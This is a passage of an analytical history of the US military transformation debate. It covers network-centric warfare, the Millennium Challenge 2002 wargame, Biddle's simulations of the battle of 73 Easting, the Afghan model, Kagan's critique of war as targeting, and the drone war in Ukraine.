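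Cebrowski and Garstka's 1998 article also relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry that a network's power grows with the square of the number of nodes, the people or machines connected to it. The rule is based on the number of pairs of nodes that can connect, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* nodes. Going from 10 nodes to 100 therefore raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950, a 110-fold increase.

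But some pairs, such as a supply clerk and a fighter pilot, may never have anything useful to tell each other. In the larger network, each unit could receive messages from 99 others instead of 9, but it has no more time to read them. Connecting units also doesn't give them more ammunition or fuel. Once the few units that need to work together are connected, further connections may add little or even get in the way.

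### What the trials showed

OFT's most striking figures came from a RAND study of a Stryker brigade, a new army unit with wheeled armoured vehicles. In May 2003 the brigade took part in an exercise at the army's Joint Readiness Training Center that required it to reach a small conflict quickly. About 75% of the brigade had networked command systems. The study compared it with a light infantry brigade without digital networks. By the study's measures, the quality of information was 80% for the Stryker brigade and 10% for the light brigade, and commanders took 3 hours in key engagements instead of 24. The light brigade suffered ten casualties for every one it inflicted, while the Stryker brigade suffered one for every one it inflicted.

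These differences in results are large, but the network was not the only thing that varied. The Office of Force Transformation acknowledged that the Stryker soldiers had ridden to the fight and arrived fresh, and that training, leadership, stable membership and firepower had also helped. A better test would have put the same brigade through the exercise twice, first with its network on and then with it off.

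The army had already tested networked forces on a larger scale in the spring of 2001, at the National Training Center in California. Two brigades of the 4th Infantry Division shared data with ground-attack aircraft from the Arizona Air National Guard. In some night attacks the aircraft did so much damage to the opposing force that the organizers had to stop and restart the exercise so the ground troops could train. The researchers credited both the network and the aircraft's precision weapons. The air force had made a cleaner comparison in the mid-1990s, when pilots flew the same type of fighter, the F-15C, with and without data links. The pilots with links did better, but air combat was unusually suited to networking, since the sky has few places to hide and pilots without links had to describe everything by radio.

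### Hammes's objection

Cebrowski and Garstka argued in their article that a company that gets far enough ahead can "lock out" its competitors. Betamax, for example, could not recover once most shops and customers had chosen VHS. They argued that networked forces might likewise get so far ahead that an enemy had no choice but to submit. The Marine colonel T. X. Hammes answered the article within months.

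Hammes argued in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that war does not work this way. A losing company can cut its losses, but states and peoples often keep fighting after their losses exceed anything they could gain, as the European powers did after 1916. An enemy can also refuse to fight the kind of war that the stronger side has chosen. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali militiamen mixed with civilians, so American sensors could not pick them out, and they learned the habits of the American raiding parties. Hammes thought the militiamen had better information than the Americans. He also doubted the value of speed. Israel could make tactical decisions faster than its opponents in Lebanon or the Palestinian uprising, but they prolonged the fight until Israelis lost the will to continue.

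Hammes also answered Metcalfe's law. He suspected that a network's complexity grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and that reliability falls as complexity rises. Going from 10 nodes to 100 would then make a network about 100 times more powerful by Metcalfe's law, but 1,000 times more complex. Hammes gave no derivation, so his cube rule deserves no more trust than Metcalfe's square rule. His stronger argument was that planning for confusion is safer than planning for nearly perfect information. A force that expects confusion will still do well if its information turns out to be nearly perfect, but one that counts on such information may lose without it.

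Hammes was sometimes unfair to his opponents. Alberts and colleagues denied that they needed perfect information, and argued that units with a shared understanding of what they did and did not know would still do better than units that each worked in ignorance. The Office of Force Transformation later accepted that no network could make battle predictable, and that America's strength in conventional warfare was driving enemies towards terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. These were reasonable answers about how to fight a battle, but the analogy with business still failed, because a company wins when its rival leaves the market, while a defeated army can go home and start an insurgency.

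### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 Joint Forces Command, the headquarters in charge of joint experiments, ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame that gave the Pentagon a chance to see how an unconventional opponent would respond to its new ideas. The game had some 13,500 participants, combined computer simulation with live troops, and cost about $250 million. Blue, the American side, used the kind of networked headquarters and fast, coordinated attacks that advocates of transformation favoured. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine lieutenant general who had already criticized the Pentagon's vision of future war, commanded Red, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

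Van Riper expected Blue to strike first and to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and attacked before Blue did, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The participants at Warrenton had discussed creating a Red team like this.

The controllers then refloated the fleet, which was defensible because thousands of troops were waiting to train and the organizers had other things to test. But the controllers also restricted Red, for instance by making Van Riper leave some of his air defences exposed, and he gave up command in protest. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in a report that the restrictions had ensured a Blue victory. Krepinevich had warned of rigged simulations ten years earlier. The first attack does not prove that networked forces were useless, because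 a simulation can exaggerate the effect of a surprise salvo, and Blue's eventual victory under these restrictions proves even less. The Pentagon pursued the ideas anyway. OFT's 2005 booklet listed the new joint headquarters and the shared information system among the things that commands around the world were about to receive.

### An army programme and a small warship

The Future Combat Systems were the army's most ambitious attempt to build a force around a network. The army began work on them in 1999, before Rumsfeld took office, and planned a family of linked armoured vehicles, drones, robots and sensors. It wanted vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft to carry, whereas an Abrams tank weighs about 70. The design relied on information from the network to protect crews, who would have much thinner armour but would see the enemy first and either kill him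 from a distance or avoid him.

Neither the network nor the vehicles developed as planned. The vehicles grew too heavy for the aircraft, and roadside bombs in Iraq killed soldiers whose sensors had given no warning. In April 2009 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, decided to cancel the vehicles because he doubted that better information could make up for less armour in close fighting. The army had spent roughly $18 billion on the programme, and it kept only some of the smaller equipment.

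While he led the Naval War College, Cebrowski promoted his favourite weapon, the "Streetfighter", a small, fast warship for coastal waters, cheap enough that the navy could accept losing it. A stealthy version appeared in Vickers and Martinage's report on the 20XX games, so ideas were moving from Cebrowski to ONA's contractors as well as the other way. OFT later built the Stiletto, an experimental high-speed craft for special operations. The navy turned the general idea of the Streetfighter into the Littoral Combat Ship, which displaced about 3,000 tons. It first hoped to pay about $220 million for each ship, but the early ones cost more than twice that, which made them too expensive to lose willingly. The navy began to retire some of them in 2021, long before the end of their planned lives.

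### What transformation kept and what it changed

Rumsfeld and Cebrowski kept much of Marshall's argument. They agreed that new technology was of little use without new organizations and operational concepts, and they wanted constant experiments. The 2001 review said that small transformed forces could have effects out of proportion to their size, much as Krepinevich had said of the panzer divisions. OFT also expected that everyone would eventually have good networks, and the advantage would then go to whoever could reorganize fastest.

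Cebrowski's Office of Force Transformation (OFT) was much surer of the answer than Marshall was. Like Marshall, OFT spoke of a hypothesis, but one of its main goals was to make its theory "the organizing principle for national military planning", and it wanted to apply the theory across the whole Pentagon. The emphasis had also moved from long-range precision strike to the network, which Cebrowski treated as the main source of power.

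Marshall had wanted concepts to come before weapons, but with the Future Combat Systems the army settled on light vehicles before anyone knew whether information could replace armour. Marshall had also been willing to shrink the forces to pay for experiments, but defence budgets rose sharply after September 2001, so for several years Rumsfeld could pay for both the old forces and the new programmes.

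## Biddle, Kagan and the evidence from the wars since 1991

Many Americans took the Gulf War of 1991 as proof that warfare was changing. Some 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands, and only 240 of them died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times higher. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), agreed that new weapons had made the coalition's result possible, but argued that the weapons could do so only because the Iraqis had made bad mistakes.

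Biddle argued that none of the usual explanations for the low American losses in 1991 worked alone. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of them fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better American tanks were not a sufficient explanation, because the Marines lost fewer tanks than the army did despite using 1960s models without thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust. At the National Training Center, army units with the newest tanks almost always lost to an American opposing force that simulated Soviet units. The Iraqis fought badly, but other armies that fought badly had inflicted much heavier losses.

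Biddle concluded that technology and skill multiply each other's effects. In *Military Power* (2004) he called the relevant skills the "modern system", which armies had developed by 1918 to survive artillery and machine guns. Soldiers spread out and move from cover to cover while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Armies combine infantry, tanks and artillery, and defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. In July 1944, for example, the Allies put more than 8,700 tons of explosives on seven kilometres of German front in Normandy in under three hours, and the entrenched Germans still stopped the British tanks that followed.

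Biddle thought that these methods would also work against precision weapons, which can only hit what someone has found. Better weapons would make mistakes far more damaging but would do much less harm to an army that made few. New technology would therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but wars between two skilled armies would change little.

### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

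On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which made them easy to spot and did not stop American shells. Their observation posts gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, many crews had learned to shelter from aircraft outside their tanks, so the Americans probably fired at many empty vehicles in the first minutes.

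The army and two research organizations later reconstructed the battle on a computer, minute by minute. They could then change a few conditions and fight it again. Biddle used eight versions:

| Iraqi tanks dug in | Iraqis warned | American thermal sights | American air supremacy | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 (the historical case) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
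| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 16 |
| No | No | No | No | 40 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | More than 25 (Americans arrive strung out) |

Correcting one Iraqi mistake raised American losses by three vehicles, and correcting the other made almost no difference. When both were corrected, the Americans lost over 70% of their force, far more than the sum of the separate effects. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its crew sees a target, so the thermal sights had nothing to detect at long range, and the two sides met at close range. Because they had warning, the Iraqi crews were also in their tanks. If the Iraqis made either mistake, the Americans could exploit it fully, and that was enough to win with few losses. The last row shows that the attackers needed skill too.

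This is good evidence that technology alone did not produce the 1991 result, but weaker evidence against Marshall's hypothesis. The simulations covered one tank battle in a desert and did not vary long-range precision strike, which ONA considered more important than tank sights. A force with the linked sensors and missiles that Krepinevich described might have destroyed the brigade before any American tank arrived. Six weeks of bombing destroyed less than 24% of the Republican Guard's tanks, but Krepinevich had said all along that the forces of 1991 were an early version of such a force.

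Biddle's advice on budgets contradicted Marshall's. Biddle thought it would be a mistake to pay for faster modernization by accepting less skilled forces, whereas Marshall had been willing to give up some readiness. But Marshall wanted to spend the savings more on experiments than on weapons, so Biddle's warning applies better to people who wanted to buy the new weapons right away.

### Hidden positions in Afghanistan

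In late 2001 small teams of American special forces directed precision bombs in support of Afghan militias, and the Taliban government fell within weeks. Many officials and commentators saw this "Afghan model" as a new way of war. Biddle based *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) on official documents, visits to the terrain and 46 interviews with participants and analysts.

The model worked very well at first. Taliban fighters stood on ridge crests, and at Bishqab in October American observers could see them from 8 to 10 kilometres away. But the Taliban soon began to use cover and smear their vehicles with mud. The better-trained foreign fighters of al Qaeda were much harder to find. On Highway 4, south of Kandahar, one of their counterattacks came within 100 to 200 metres of American and allied positions before anyone noticed it.

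In March 2002 American commanders concentrated every available surveillance system on the battlefield of Operation Anaconda, an area of ten by ten kilometres. Before ground troops made contact, the commanders had found fewer than 50% of the al Qaeda positions they eventually identified. Most of the fire American troops received came from undetected positions. Bombing did not always destroy the known positions either. The defenders of one command post, surrounded by at least five craters from satellite-guided bombs, kept fighting until infantry overran it.

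The 50% figure comes from one small battle in mountains full of hiding places. It may also be too high, because it leaves out any positions the Americans never identified. Still, an army that can find almost half its enemy's positions before it attacks has a large advantage. Krepinevich had expected enemies to dig in and hide, so Anaconda fits his study better than the idea that sensors would make the battlefield transparent.

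Biddle came closest to a controlled comparison in his account of the fighting at the Arghestan Bridge, near Kandahar airport. On 5 December 2001 an untrained Afghan faction attacked a dug-in al Qaeda position with American air support and failed repeatedly. The next day a more skilled faction, also with American air support, attacked the same position and took it. The first day's fighting may have weakened the defenders, so skill may not fully explain the different results, but the case supports Biddle's claim that air power could not make up for every weakness in an ally.

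### Replies to Biddle

Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith defended the Afghan model in "Winning with Allies" (2005–06). They argued that allies on the ground and aircraft overhead put an enemy in a dilemma. If he gathers his troops to stop the ground attack, aircraft can destroy them, and if he scatters them to survive the bombing, even a modest ground force can defeat them piece by piece. An ally may therefore need much less skill than Biddle thought. They also pointed to northern Iraq in 2003, where special forces and Kurdish fighters used a similar method.

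The dilemma is real, but it is less severe for a skilled enemy whose troops can fight from dispersed, hidden positions. Biddle had already accepted that the model would work where local allies were about as skilled and motivated as their enemies, so the remaining disagreement was about how far air power could make up for a gap in skill or motivation.

Michael Horowitz and Marshall's former colleague Stephen Rosen doubted in a 2005 review that *Military Power* had refuted the case for an RMA. In his reply to reviewers, Biddle objected that none of the definitions offered by RMA advocates identified a single revolution in conventional warfare since 1918. By this standard, even the German armoured offensives of 1939–42 were not revolutionary. CSBA replied in 2010 that his claim was plausible only because he left out nuclear weapons. Leaving them out was reasonable in a debate about conventional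 forces. More importantly, all three of Biddle's case studies were land campaigns, so they can't show whether the aircraft carrier revolutionized war at sea, or whether long-range missiles might do so again.

### Kagan on war as target destruction

In "War and Aftermath", published in the Hoover Institution's magazine *Policy Review* in August 2003, the military historian Frederick Kagan accepted that the Pentagon's methods could win battles. But he argued that Rumsfeld and his supporters had reduced war to "a targeting drill", in which the enemy gives up after losing enough targets. He said they had paid little attention to who would govern afterwards.

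Kagan asked readers to imagine the United States attacking a dictatorship using almost no ground troops of its own. Precision weapons destroy the army, the paramilitary police, the communications and part of the electricity supply, and the government flees. Nobody is left to stop looting and revenge killings. Local strongmen restore some order, and when foreign troops arrive to install a government, they must first remove the strongmen. Kagan thought Afghanistan had followed this pattern, with warlords using CIA money to set up their own territories.

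Kagan also saw a problem with the army's plans for light vehicles. Their crews would have to shoot first to survive, but peacekeepers cannot shoot everyone who might be dangerous. In April 2003 American armoured columns drove into Baghdad without knowing exactly what was there, and the government collapsed. Cebrowski still concluded that the army's tanks should weigh at most half as much. Kagan added that the ground invasion had made the bombing more effective, because Saddam Hussein had to concentrate his troops to oppose it. Kagan used this reasoning to argue for a larger army, while Andres and colleagues later used it to defend the Afghan model.

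For every unit on a long mission, the army needed another recovering and a third in training. He therefore estimated that it would take more than 14 active divisions to sustain the missions in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans. The army had ten, and Rumsfeld was trying to cut its size.

In Iraq, the invasion force was large enough to defeat the army but too small to keep order, and an insurgency followed. Kagan himself was too hopeful in 2003, when he thought the early failures had probably not put American political goals out of reach. The pursuit of precision weapons also cannot explain everything that went wrong. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred many members of the ruling party from government jobs, and it could have done both even with a much larger force in the country.

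Kagan later helped argue for the "surge" of 2007, in which President Bush sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq. Violence then fell sharply. Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro studied the decline in "Testing the Surge" (2012), using military records of violence and interviews with coalition officers. They concluded that the extra troops and a revolt by Sunni tribes against al Qaeda had worked together, and that neither would have been enough alone. This supports Kagan's view that order required troops on the ground, but order also required Iraqi politics to change.

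In *Finding the Target* (2006), Kagan extended the criticism to the 1990s, arguing that American strategists had been "so caught up with the minutiae of technology" that they lost sight of war's purpose (quoted in Armed Forces Journal's *Challenging the technocrats*, 2007). He preferred the reforms that followed Vietnam, when the services changed their training and doctrine to meet the Soviet threat in Europe. According to Mark Clark's review of the book, Kagan argued that transformation works best when it has a clear problem to solve.

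Marshall had drawn the opposite lesson, that the lack of a major enemy gave the United States time to experiment. Kagan also warned that revolutions come from the interaction of several states, not from one country's programme. This criticism also hardly applies to ONA, whose studies and wargames had dealt at length with how opponents might respond. Kagan's main charge, about political order, applies only in part. Rumsfeld used a fast, light force to overthrow governments, whereas the designers of the 20XX games assumed that fear of nuclear escalation would make both sides reluctant to attempt this. But ONA's studies gave little attention to occupation. Blackwell's plan for defeating Iran put occupation and peace enforcement in a final phase, after the fighting that interested him.

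Marshall's own responsibility for Iraq is harder to judge. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014) blamed his faith in the RMA for encouraging Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare, and argued that his preoccupation with the RMA and China led him to ignore terrorism. But it also noted that, according to his biographers Krepinevich and Watts, he had doubts about the plans for the war. They were his protégés, so their account needs some caution. Even so, influencing Rumsfeld's general ideas would not make Marshall responsible for the invasion plan.

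### What the proponents had expected by 2011

Barry Watts, from the other side of the debate, reviewed the forecasts in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011). Precision strike had not spread as quickly as many people in the early 1990s had expected, and two sides with similar weapons had not yet faced each other. In its announcement of the study, CSBA (2011) quoted his finding that the United States was "still the only power" able to conduct such strikes worldwide.

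Precision weapons had improved American bombing. About 92% of the more than 230,000 munitions used in the air campaign of 1991 were unguided. In Iraq in 2003, American and allied aircraft used fewer than 28,000 munitions, about 65% of them guided. A Pentagon advisory board had estimated after the Gulf War that guided weapons were 12 to 20 times more effective per target destroyed. For munitions, this meets Krepinevich's tenfold standard, though he applied it to whole forces. CSBA argued in its 2010 report that the services had mostly used the new weapons to do familiar things more efficiently. It compared the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to Germany's campaign in Poland in 1939, because none of the opponents could respond in kind.

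This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks those wars disproved the RMA, but it also means the wars could not confirm it. Watts moved the expected date of the changes to 2040–2050, by which time carriers might be unable to survive within reach of an enemy's anti-access capabilities. Thomas Mahnken, in *Weapons* (2011), likewise expected the American lead to shrink as other states and armed groups acquired precision weapons.

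The 2010 CSBA report also corrected the strategists of the 1990s, who had concentrated on long-range systems. Guided mortar rounds, artillery shells and small rockets were becoming cheap enough to spread widely, even to groups such as Hezbollah, a point that soon proved important.

### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a war in which both sides had drones, satellite information and precision weapons. In "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Biddle argued that these technologies had still not produced a revolution. Both armies had lost many tanks, but Germany had lost more tanks in 1943 than it owned when the year began. Results also varied too much for the weapons to explain them. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv and advanced quickly, but in the summer of 2023 they made little progress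 against deep, prepared defences in the south. Biddle thought depth, reserves and skill explained the difference, as they had in both world wars.

Small attack drones became much more important after he wrote. In a February 2025 study for the British institute RUSI, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that tactical drones caused 60–70% of the damage and destruction of Russian equipment. They also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, failed to reach their targets. Both figures can be true because the drones are cheap enough to send several at one target. If 70% fail and each attempt is independent, five drones have an 83% chance of hitting the target at least once.

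Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, was less impressed. He wrote in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025 that 43% of his team's sorties hit their intended targets, or between 20 and 30% counting the missions they called off. Many of the hits were on targets that another weapon had already struck. He thought mortars could often have done the same job for less money.

Artificial intelligence could change these numbers. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight could raise its success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Jamming the pilot's radio link would then matter much less. But the estimate was for particular systems, and a person or machine must still find the target.

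The drones have made Biddle's theory harder to apply. Soldiers near the front survive by dispersing and hiding, as he would expect, but they may have to disperse so widely that even skilled troops cannot gather enough force for a breakthrough, which would be a real change. Ukraine's attack into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is evidence that breakthroughs are still possible, because the Ukrainians surprised a weakly defended border and took several hundred square miles. The Russians later used drones against Ukrainian supply roads and recovered most of the ground by the following spring.

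The war in Ukraine began only a few years before the period in which the 20XX games were set, roughly 2025 to 2030. The designers were right that unmanned systems would be everywhere, that moving in the open would be very dangerous, and that ships would be vulnerable near a hostile coast. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but it sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with missiles in April 2022 and later used missiles and sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the western Black Sea.

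Their picture of land warfare was much less accurate. Short-range artillery had largely disappeared from the games, but both armies in Ukraine fired thousands of shells a day. The designers had also assumed that attack would generally beat defence, but for most of the war in Ukraine attackers have suffered heavy losses for small gains. The rule that whatever is seen can be killed turned out to favour the defender, who can stay hidden while the attacker has to move.

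The games were more accurate in predicting a long stalemate in which each side keeps striking the other's power and oil installations. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's electricity grid, and Ukraine has sent long-range drones against Russian refineries.
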